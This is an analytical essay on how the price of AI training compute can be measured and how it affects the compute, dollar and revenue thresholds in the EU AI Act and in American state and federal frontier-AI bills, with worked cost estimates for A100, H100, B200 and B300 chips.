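# Measuring the Real Price of Training Compute for Regulatory Thresholds

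## What training compute is and what its price could mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Legislators use it to decide which models a law on advanced AI covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and an American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Some bills have added a threshold for the dollar cost of that computing. Chips tend to perform each operation more cheaply over time, and better training methods get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold of either kind covers a different set of models each year. A regulator who wants to correct for this needs to know the price of training compute, but that phrase can mean at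 least three things, which do not always rise or fall together.

### Operations, accelerators and utilisation

To train a model, a developer runs it over a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation. Most operations act on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the count to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at full speed for a week, it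 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. About 530,000 such chips would be needed to perform 10^26 operations in that week.

The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images; others, such as Google's TPUs, are custom designs. Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed for each number format. A format with fewer bits stores numbers less precisely but lets the chip work faster. Each halving of the bits, say from 16 (FP16 or BF16) to 8 (FP8), roughly doubles the operations per second. Datasheets often also quote a "sparse" peak, which is twice as high but applies only when half the numbers are zero, in a certain pattern, a condition ordinary training runs do not meet.

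No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same title.)

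These quantities are enough to estimate training compute from the outside:

F = N × H × L × U

Here F is the number of operations, N the number of accelerators, H each accelerator's peak speed in the number format used, L the length of the run in seconds and U the utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, that cluster delivers about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second, so it would need about 71 days to perform the 4 × 10^25 operations that Erben and colleagues attribute to the model.

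Training compute can also be estimated from the model's design, at roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method in the training compute annex to its guidelines for general-purpose models. The hardware-based method is the useful one for studying prices because developers pay for accelerator-hours.

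A company can spend much more on computing during a project than the cost of the operations that the law counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, whereas the AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out experiments that a developer discards, although the developer still pays for them.

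### Three prices

The cost of a training run is the price of an operation times the number of operations:

C = p × F

C is the cost of the run in dollars, and p is the price per delivered operation, meaning a useful operation the chip actually performs. The price p equals the price of an accelerator-hour divided by the number of useful operations the chip performs in that hour, which is its peak speed times utilisation times 3,600 seconds. A developer who raises utilisation from 30% to 45% pays the same hourly rent but a third less per operation.

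The identity contains no term for how well the developer uses the operations. For that one needs algorithmic efficiency, written A, which measures how much capability a given amount of training compute yields compared with a base year. If this year's methods reach with 5 × 10^25 operations what took 10^26 in the base year, A equals 2. Effective compute is then

E = A × F

or, in words, the number of operations that the run would have needed with base-year methods. Since the cost of the run is still p × F, the price of one unit of effective compute is p × F divided by A × F, which leaves p / A. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older estimates in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. If that were right, p / A would halve every nine months even while chips and rents stood still.

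The price of training compute can therefore mean the price per accelerator-hour, per delivered operation or per unit of effective compute. In a hypothetical example of how far these prices can diverge, a developer rents one chip in year 0 and a newer, faster one in year 2.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per accelerator-hour | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Useful operations per accelerator-hour | 1 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^18 |
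| Price per 10^18 delivered operations (p) | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | 1 | 2 |
| Price per 10^18 units of effective compute (p / A) | $2.00 | $0.50 |

The hourly price has risen by half, the price of an operation has halved, and the price of a unit of effective compute has fallen by three quarters. In year 0, a run of 10^26 operations cost $200 million. In year 2, a developer trains an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations for $50 million. The earlier run reaches a threshold of 10^26 operations and exceeds one of $100 million, while the later run falls below both.

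The three prices also differ in how easy they are to observe. Cloud companies post hourly prices. Calculating the price per delivered operation requires a figure for utilisation, which developers know and outsiders mostly guess. The third price depends on algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to infer from experiments and the records of past models. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure.

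### Two meanings of "real"

Economists and journalists use the "real" price of computing in two senses. An inflation-adjusted price is a price divided by a general price index, such as a consumer price index, to express it in constant purchasing power. A quality-adjusted price holds the product's characteristics constant over time, so a better chip at the same price counts as a price cut.

Suppose that general prices rise by 5% over the two years of the example. The inflation-adjusted price of an accelerator-hour goes from $2.00 to about $2.86, a rise of 43%. If one takes operations as the measure of quality, the quality-adjusted price falls by 50%. Someone could truthfully report either figure as the change in the real price of compute. (Applying both corrections gives a fall of 52%.)

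A law might cover training runs that cost more than $100 million, with an agency instructed to keep that sum constant "in real terms". Adjusting for inflation would raise the threshold to $105 million. Keeping the number of operations the money buys constant would lower it to $50 million, and keeping effective compute constant would lower it to $25 million. A developer who spends $60 million in year 2 would be exempt under the $105 million threshold but covered under either of the others.

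Each of these lines is defensible for some purpose. A legislature that mainly wants to spare small firms will want to adjust for inflation, since a $105 million run now takes the same spending power as a $100 million run did before. If the aim is to catch models above a fixed level of capability, that adjustment moves the threshold in the wrong direction. A regulator therefore has to say which sense of "real" it means and, if it means the quality-adjusted sense, which quality it is holding constant. Dividing rent by operations is a crude adjustment for quality, because it ignores memory, the speed of the links between chips and everything else that makes one accelerator more useful than another.

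### What 10^25 and 10^26 operations cost

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, converted the European and American thresholds into dollars in a short note, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed an H100 running in FP8 at 40% utilisation and rented at $2 an hour, a price he based on bulk discounts.

The calculation starts from the datasheet, which gives 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for FP8. That figure assumes sparsity, which the datasheet does not explain, so Clark halved it and rounded to 2,000 trillion. At 40% utilisation the chip delivers 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69.4 million at $2 each. A run of 10^25 operations takes a tenth as many, 3.47 million, and costs $6.94 million. Clark then multiplied both costs by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures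 and "general screwups", giving $104 million and $10.4 million.

He also calculated the cost of 10^26 operations on the older A100, at $0.80 an hour, in BF16 and at 60% utilisation. It came to $119 million before the allowance for mishaps. The A100 cost less than half as much per hour as the H100 but about 70% more per operation.

From this, Clark concluded that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, the French developer Mistral. He predicted that the European Union would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

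The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are debatable. As utilisation rises from 20% to 60%, the cost of 10^26 operations falls from $139 million to $46 million. The number format matters as much, since training in 16-bit rather than 8-bit doubles the H100 figure to $139 million. Clark noted that some leading laboratories already trained in FP8, but a year later Erben and colleagues still described 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least publicly. The thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The assumed rent of $2 an hour was low. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, shows H100 contracts at $2.50 to $3.10 an hour in the first quarter of 2024, which would have made the run cost $87 million to $108 million. Heim and Koessler, who arrived at $70 million and $7 million using a rent of $1.80, called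 their own assumption rather optimistic.

The same steps work for NVIDIA's newer B200 chip. NVIDIA (2026) lists an eight-chip server at 36 petaFLOP/s in FP8 without sparsity, so each chip has a peak of 4,500 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a chip delivers 6.48 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take 15.4 million chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $7.99 an hour in November 2026 for renting a B200 on demand, or without a long commitment. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $123 million, and one of 10^25 operations costs $12.3 million.

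Because this compares a bulk discount with a posted price, it isn't good evidence of a steep rise since 2024. Sarı also gives a median of $5.02 for reserved rental of the B300, where the customer commits for a period. The B300 is closely related to the B200, and Lockwood lists the same FP8 speed for both. At the reserved rate, 10^26 operations cost $77 million. The table compares these results, using Clark's utilisation for each type of chip (40% for the B200 and B300) but leaving out his allowance for mishaps.

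| Chip and rental terms | Price per hour | Price per 10^18 operations | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, Clark's assumption, 2024 | $0.80 | $1.19 | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| H100, Clark's assumption, 2024 | $2.00 | $0.69 | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| H100, on demand, November 2026 | $3.92 | $1.36 | $13.6 million | $136 million |
| B200, on demand, November 2026 | $7.99 | $1.23 | $12.3 million | $123 million |
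| B300, reserved, November 2026 | $5.02 | $0.77 | $7.7 million | $77 million |

Contract prices probably give the fairest comparison over time. They fell by roughly 10% to 30%, from $87 million to $108 million for the H100 in early 2024 to $77 million for the B300 in late 2026, though the two figures come from different sources and cover different contract lengths. The long-run trend would suggest a much larger fall. Heim and Koessler cite a 2023 estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years, which would have cut the cost by more than half in that time. Scarcity explains at least some of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that rents for the H100, by then an old chip, had risen by 40%. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that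 rents were falling, so the 2026 figures may not hold for long.

The choice among these rents can determine whether a run crosses a dollar threshold. With Clark's allowance for mishaps, a run of 10^26 operations costs $185 million at the posted B200 price and $116 million at the reserved B300 price. SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 an hour on its own index in April 2026. At that rent the run costs $85 million, so a law with a $100 million threshold would not cover it.

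## Laws that draw the line in operations, dollars or revenue

Legislators in California and New York have both passed bills that covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. Neither test survives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and New York took the figure out of its RAISE Act in March 2026. The main AI laws now identify a model by its operations alone. The American ones then look at the developer's revenue to decide how heavy its duties are. This was the position in December 2026:

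| Law or bill | Operations | Test of the developer's size | Who may change the numbers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (rebuttable) | None | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Legislature | Amended March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
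| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Legislature | Enacted; main duties start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | Introduced July 2026, sent to House committees |
| Anthropic draft bill | 10^25 | Probably AI revenue or AI spending | Congress | Leaked October 2026, due for revision |

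### What the current laws and bills count

The European figure is a presumption that a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's August 2026 comparison, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Act's underlying standard is "high-impact capabilities", which it defines relative to the most advanced models, so 10^25 is a proxy for a standard that changes as those models improve.

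California's definition has no such way out. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the online archive of AI laws AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report on each model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

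New York adopted the same two definitions in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed with definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "materially identical". Large developers in Illinois must have a framework from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

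The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan federal bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but adds spending to the test for developers. A large frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending means the costs the developer actually paid or incurred in developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, so it comes from the company's own accounts and needs no estimate of market prices. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind, a provision aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws,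 so its thresholds would matter more than theirs. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to committee on 23 July 2026.

In October, Politico published a version of Anthropic's draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft sets the line at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this line would eventually cover startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said that the draft represents the proposals in a framework the company published in June. That framework would cover a developer with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*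 (Chen (陈), 2026), a Chinese report on the leak. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of the draft that affects state law, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, but it has not announced a change to the operations figure.

### Who may change the numbers

The European Commission has the most freedom to change its threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so by delegated act, a regulation the Commission adopts itself but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change. The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by late August 2026, since the Center for Data Innovation's comparison still gave it as 10^25.

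SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power. Each year the California Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions still fit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must take into account, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

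New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, contrasts this with California's reliance on recommendations. But the office's authority is to make rules that implement the act, and the act's definitions set both thresholds, so the office probably cannot replace them. From 2028, it can recommend amendments in its annual report.

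The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the operations, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, and inflation, and publish the result. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower an operations threshold if the law is meant to keep covering equally capable models. The Under Secretary could not lower it, even if a review found that algorithms had improved in this way.

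Other drafters leave the decision to Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the Anthropic draft as rigid because only Congress could strengthen its rules.

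### The two dollar tests

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer was to assess the cost itself, using average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the dollar figure was meant to exclude small companies' models.

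Under the bill, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations figures every year from 2027 to reflect technological developments, but it could not have changed the dollar figures. Those would have risen each year with the California consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. This would have adjusted them for inflation but not for changes in how much computing a dollar buys. Rounding to the nearest $100 also implies more precision than the underlying price has, since the two B200 rental prices quoted in the previous section differ by a factor of more than two.

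*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how an earlier draft of the bill accounted for better training methods. The draft also covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the developer expected it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than that. The final bill had no such clause and relied on the agency's yearly reset instead.

The price of compute would also have affected the penalties. For the most serious violations, California's attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. A developer would have had a reason to underestimate that cost even when its model was plainly covered.

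New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar test. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model made from such a model by knowledge distillation also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The act did not index these dollar amounts or give an agency power to change them.

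The definition of compute cost narrowed as the bill advanced. The first version, from the New York State Assembly, referred to average market prices of cloud compute in the United States. A later version, from the New York State Senate, specified average published prices. The version that passed counted only the final training run.

The $5 million figure drew the sharpest criticism, but the act's duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on one distilled model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an assessment by the law firm BurgherGray, therefore overstates the figure's reach when it describes it as low enough to subject well-funded startups to the full set of duties.

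Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislative leaders, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the dollar threshold and the distillation clause. The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March by the calendar, so the dollar test may technically have been in force for eight days. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

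### Which half of the test decides

Both bills joined their main conditions with "and". A run of F operations at a price of p per delivered operation costs p × F, so the requirement that it cost more than $100 million is the same as requiring F to exceed $100 million / p. A covered run therefore had to exceed the larger of two numbers:

F > max(10^26, $100 million / p)

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million coincide when the price of compute, p, is $1 per 10^18 operations. Above that price, every run of more than 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the dollar condition excludes nobody. Below it, a run can exceed 10^26 operations and still cost less than $100 million, so the dollar condition alone determines which runs are covered.

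Multiplying this price by the number of operations a chip delivers in an hour gives an hourly rent. An H100 training in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation delivers about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the two halves of the test meet at a rent of $1.42 an hour. Faster chips and shorter number formats raise the rent at which they meet.

| Chip, number format and utilisation | Useful operations per hour | Rent below which the dollar half decides |
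| --- | --- | --- |
| A100, 16-bit, 60% | 0.67 × 10^18 | $0.67 |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 1.42 × 10^18 | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% | 2.85 × 10^18 | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% | 3.24 × 10^18 | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit, 40% | 6.48 × 10^18 | $6.48 |

While California was debating SB 1047, it was unclear whether the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations or its threshold of $100 million would determine which models it covered. SemiAnalysis gives H100 contract rents of $2.50 to $3.10 an hour for early 2024. That range includes the crossover price for 8-bit training, at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The range is well above the crossover price for 16-bit training, so the operations threshold would have determined coverage for those models.

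In 2026 it was still uncertain whether the operations half or the dollar half of the test would decide which models were covered. At the posted B200 price of $7.99, the operations half decides for both 16-bit and 8-bit runs. At the April price of $3.68 on SemiAnalysis' index, it still decides for 16-bit runs, but an 8-bit run would not cost $100 million until it reached 1.76 × 10^26 operations. An 8-bit run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million at the posted price and $97 million at the index price, so either bill would cover the model only at the posted price.

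Once the dollar threshold determines which models are covered, the equivalent threshold in operations rises as computing gets cheaper. It is 2 × 10^26 operations at a price of $0.50 per 10^18 operations, and 4 × 10^26 at $0.25. SB 1047 would have raised it further by indexing the dollar threshold to inflation. Suppose the price p starts at $1 per 10^18 operations and falls by 28% a year, in line with the older estimate that the operations a dollar buys double every 2.1 years. With consumer prices rising by 3% a year, the threshold in operations would rise by about 43% a year and reach 6 × 10^26 after five years.

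The dollar threshold would also have limited what the California agency could do. Suppose training methods improved and the agency responded by cutting the operations threshold to 5 × 10^25. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 6 × 10^25 costs $60 million, so the model would still have been outside the law because it cost less than $100 million. The agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it below $100 million / p operations.

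As chips get cheaper, a dollar threshold exempts larger training runs, which may have been what the drafters wanted. The threshold automatically spares companies with modest budgets, and anyone who thinks only rich developers should carry these duties will see the growing exemption as a benefit. But the threshold is a poor guide to what a model can do, because a model does not become less capable when the chips used to train it get cheaper.

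The lower thresholds for fine-tuned and distilled models would have behaved differently. For fine-tuned models under SB 1047, the operations and dollar thresholds are equivalent at $0.33 per 10^18 operations. That is far below any price in the previous section, so for some time the operations threshold would have determined which models were covered. New York's clause on distilled models had a $5 million threshold but no operations threshold of its own. That sum buys 5 × 10^24 operations at $1 per 10^18 and twice as many at half the price, so larger distillation runs would have gone uncovered each time the price fell.

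### What the drafters left undefined

Neither bill specified which cloud providers' prices to average, or how. "Cloud compute" includes both the large general-purpose clouds and the specialists that rent out little except GPUs, and an average could count every price list equally or weight each by sales. New York's final version limited the average to published American prices, which excluded privately negotiated discounts, but SB 1047 had no such limit.

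New York's wording also left the length of the rental contract open, because both on-demand and reserved prices are published. At the November 2026 rents in the previous section, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million on demand and less than that on reserved terms.

The bills also did not specify a chip. "Average market prices of cloud compute" most naturally means prices for the chips a developer used, but it could also mean an average over everything on offer. Before the allowance for mishaps, Clark's estimates for 10^26 operations on the A100 and the H100 fall on opposite sides of $100 million. Using cloud prices solved the problem of developers that own their chips and pay no rent, but the bills did not say how to price a custom chip that no cloud company offers. A developer that trained on one would have had to use the price of a substitute, and its choice of substitute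 could determine whether it crossed the threshold.

Both bills used compute prices at the start of training. Runs last months, and developers now train models in stages, with reinforcement learning after the main run, so it is not clear which day counts as the start when a law adds the stages together. SB 1047 used a second date, "the time of training", for its penalties, so one model could have had two costs.

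SB 1047 also did not specify whether to count failed training runs, while New York counted only the final run. Clark's allowance for bugs and cluster failures adds 50%, which suggests that counting failed runs could raise the total by about half.

Both bills left these choices to the developer, subject only to the word "reasonably". A company close to the line could have picked reserved rates on the newest chips and defended each choice. By the criteria in SB 53, the dollar test does fairly well on advance notice, since the price is fixed at the start of training, but badly on simplicity and outside verification.

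### The move to revenue

The reasons given for New York's change had little to do with any of this. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reported that Hochul said the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Andrews also wrote that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while sponsors wanted stronger rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the change may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states at once.

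Regulating the company can also be defended on principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a case for focusing regulation on the businesses that build frontier AI more than on individual models, with yearly spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors use similar reasoning. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, said that tying coverage to large AI investments spares smaller innovators.

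Revenue measures how much a company sells, whatever it sells. A regulator can read it from the company's accounts, and it does not depend on the price of a chip. But it is a poor guide to the model a company trains. A startup with ample venture capital and no sales might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $300 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. Under the RAISE Act as first passed, that run would have made the startup a large developer with the full set of duties. Under the amended act, it is only a frontier developer, with lighter duties. The original act would not have covered a software company with $600 million in sales that spends $85 million on a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the amended act treats it as large.

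The amendment also extended the law to cheaper training runs. Previously, a model was covered only if it met the $100 million condition. The new $500 million condition only divides developers into two groups, so any developer that passes 10^26 operations must now provide at least the basic reports, however little the run cost.

If the startup spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover it, because either revenue or spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so without sales the startup would not count as large. Because both proposals count spending, coverage would again depend on the price of compute. When chips get cheaper, a developer can run the same research programme for less money and may drop below the spending threshold. The regulator would still not need to estimate an average market price, since it could use the company's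 actual bills.

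## Finding out what compute costs

Both dollar tests relied on average market prices for cloud compute, but rental prices for the same chip vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists July 2026 prices for the H100 from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. By Clark's calculation, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million hours on that chip, so the run would cost $48 million at the lowest price and $426 million at the highest. Large developers mostly pay neither price, because they rent on private contracts or buy their chips, and a few companies design their own.

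### List prices, spot prices and contracts

List prices are public. The highest come from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest general-purpose clouds. Google, for example, lists a server with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or $11.06 per chip. Neoclouds, which specialize in GPUs, usually charge less. SemiAnalysis warns that customers may not be paying the posted prices. Providers tend to keep an on-demand price fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. During those months, a regulator could have learned little from posted prices about what a new customer would have had to pay.

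Spot prices are also public. These are discounted rates for idle chips, which the provider can take back at short notice. AIMultiple put the discount on modern GPUs at 46% off the same provider's on-demand price in November 2026, not counting the cost of restarting interrupted work. Interruptions are very disruptive to a training run that links thousands of chips for months, so the spot price is probably a poor guide to what a large developer pays. Spot prices are also not always low. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

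Most spending on rented compute is under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. AI laboratories dominate the longest contracts, which last four or five years, and a single deal can cover the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. The laboratory often helps design the cluster and may pay part of the rent in advance, so the contract price is not for a standard product. The price may also be out of date, as SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

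Outsiders learn about these contracts mainly from surveys and leaks. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, has the same difficulty. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) states its preliminary understanding that undisclosed private agreements account for most of the market's value. An agency enforcing a dollar threshold could see a developer's contract only if the law let it demand a copy.

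### Chips that the developer owns

A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so a regulator has to work out an hourly cost from the purchase price. That price is hard to find because manufacturers quote server prices on request and the largest buyers negotiate their own. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the H100 at about $30,000. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), the chip's price rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage.

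Hashrate Index's *Announcement* describes an attempt to fill the gap by collecting sellers' advertised prices for complete eight-chip servers. The median is $324,438 for a new H100 server, or $40,555 per chip, and $246,000 for a refurbished one. The figure for a server with the newer B300 is $544,280, but individual sellers ask from $399,999 to $682,000. Nobody outside the deals knows how much less than the asking price buyers pay.

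Economists call the yearly cost of using equipment one owns its user cost:

yearly cost = purchase price × (interest rate + wear + expected fall in the price of equivalent new hardware)

The interest rate covers the return that the owner gives up by tying money up in chips, or the interest on a loan. Wear covers breakdowns and ageing. The last term is there because a chip loses value when buyers can get the same performance more cheaply, even if it works as well as on the day it arrived. With an interest rate of 10%, wear of 5% and an expected price fall of 25%, a $30,000 chip costs

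$30,000 × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.25) = $12,000 a year.

If the chip has work for 90% of the year's 8,760 hours, that comes to about $1.52 an hour, before power and hosting. (This 90% is occupancy, the share of hours in which the chip is busy, and is separate from utilisation.)

The expected price fall is the largest of the three rates and the hardest to estimate. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to data from the research group Epoch AI and finds that the price of a given 16-bit speed falls by 30% a year. Rating each chip by its speed in the shortest number format it supports gives a fall of 41%. In the example, these rates raise the hourly cost to $1.71 and $2.13 respectively.

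Company accounts give a much lower figure. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, note that firms write off their accelerators over five or six years and that investors dispute whether the chips keep their value that long. Spreading $30,000 evenly over six years gives $5,000 a year, or $0.63 an hour at the same occupancy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) also spreads the price evenly, but over three years, which doubles the figure. It then adds power and maintenance, which total $0.14 an hour in its example. Neither calculation includes interest.

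A shortage can make the last term of the user-cost formula negative. Barkr's index of used GPU prices rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, or about 10% a year. An owner who expected this rise to continue would replace the 0.25 in the example with −0.10 and get $1,500 a year, or $0.19 an hour. Contract rents were rising steeply at the time, so the formula would have shown compute getting cheaper for owners while renters struggled to find any. A regulator using this method would do better to estimate the price decline from a long-run trend than from last year's prices.

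The $30,000 also covers only the chip. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the rest of the server multiplies the cost of a chip by 1.64, and the network linking the servers by a further 1.23. That brings the full cost to about $60,500 per chip and the user cost to $3.07 an hour. These figures may be too high for a large buyer, because the 1.64 is based on NVIDIA's own DGX servers, and HGX servers suit large clusters better. The table applies five prices to Clark's 34.7 million chip-hours. The two rents include power and hosting, while the owner's costs do not.

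| Basis for an H100 | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip alone, written off over six years | $0.63 | $22 million |
| Chip alone, user cost | $1.52 | $53 million |
| One-year contract, April 2026 (midpoint) | $2.40 | $83 million |
| Chip, server and network, user cost | $3.07 | $107 million |
| Google's list price, July 2026 | $11.06 | $384 million |

Chips are even harder to price when the company that uses them also designs them. Google uses its TPUs in its own data centres and rents some out, and Cottier and colleagues could find no purchase prices for them. They estimated the cost of each generation first from the cost of manufacturing the chip, and then from the price of a comparable GPU. For the TPU v4, the first method gave $2,203 and the second $12,119. Manufacturing cost leaves out Google's spending on research and design, while the GPU price includes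 a seller's markup that Google does not pay. The researchers used the geometric mean of the two, $5,176. That is a sensible compromise for studying trends, but a company close to a legal threshold could argue for the lower figure, and a regulator would have trouble proving it wrong.

### Epoch AI's estimates of training costs

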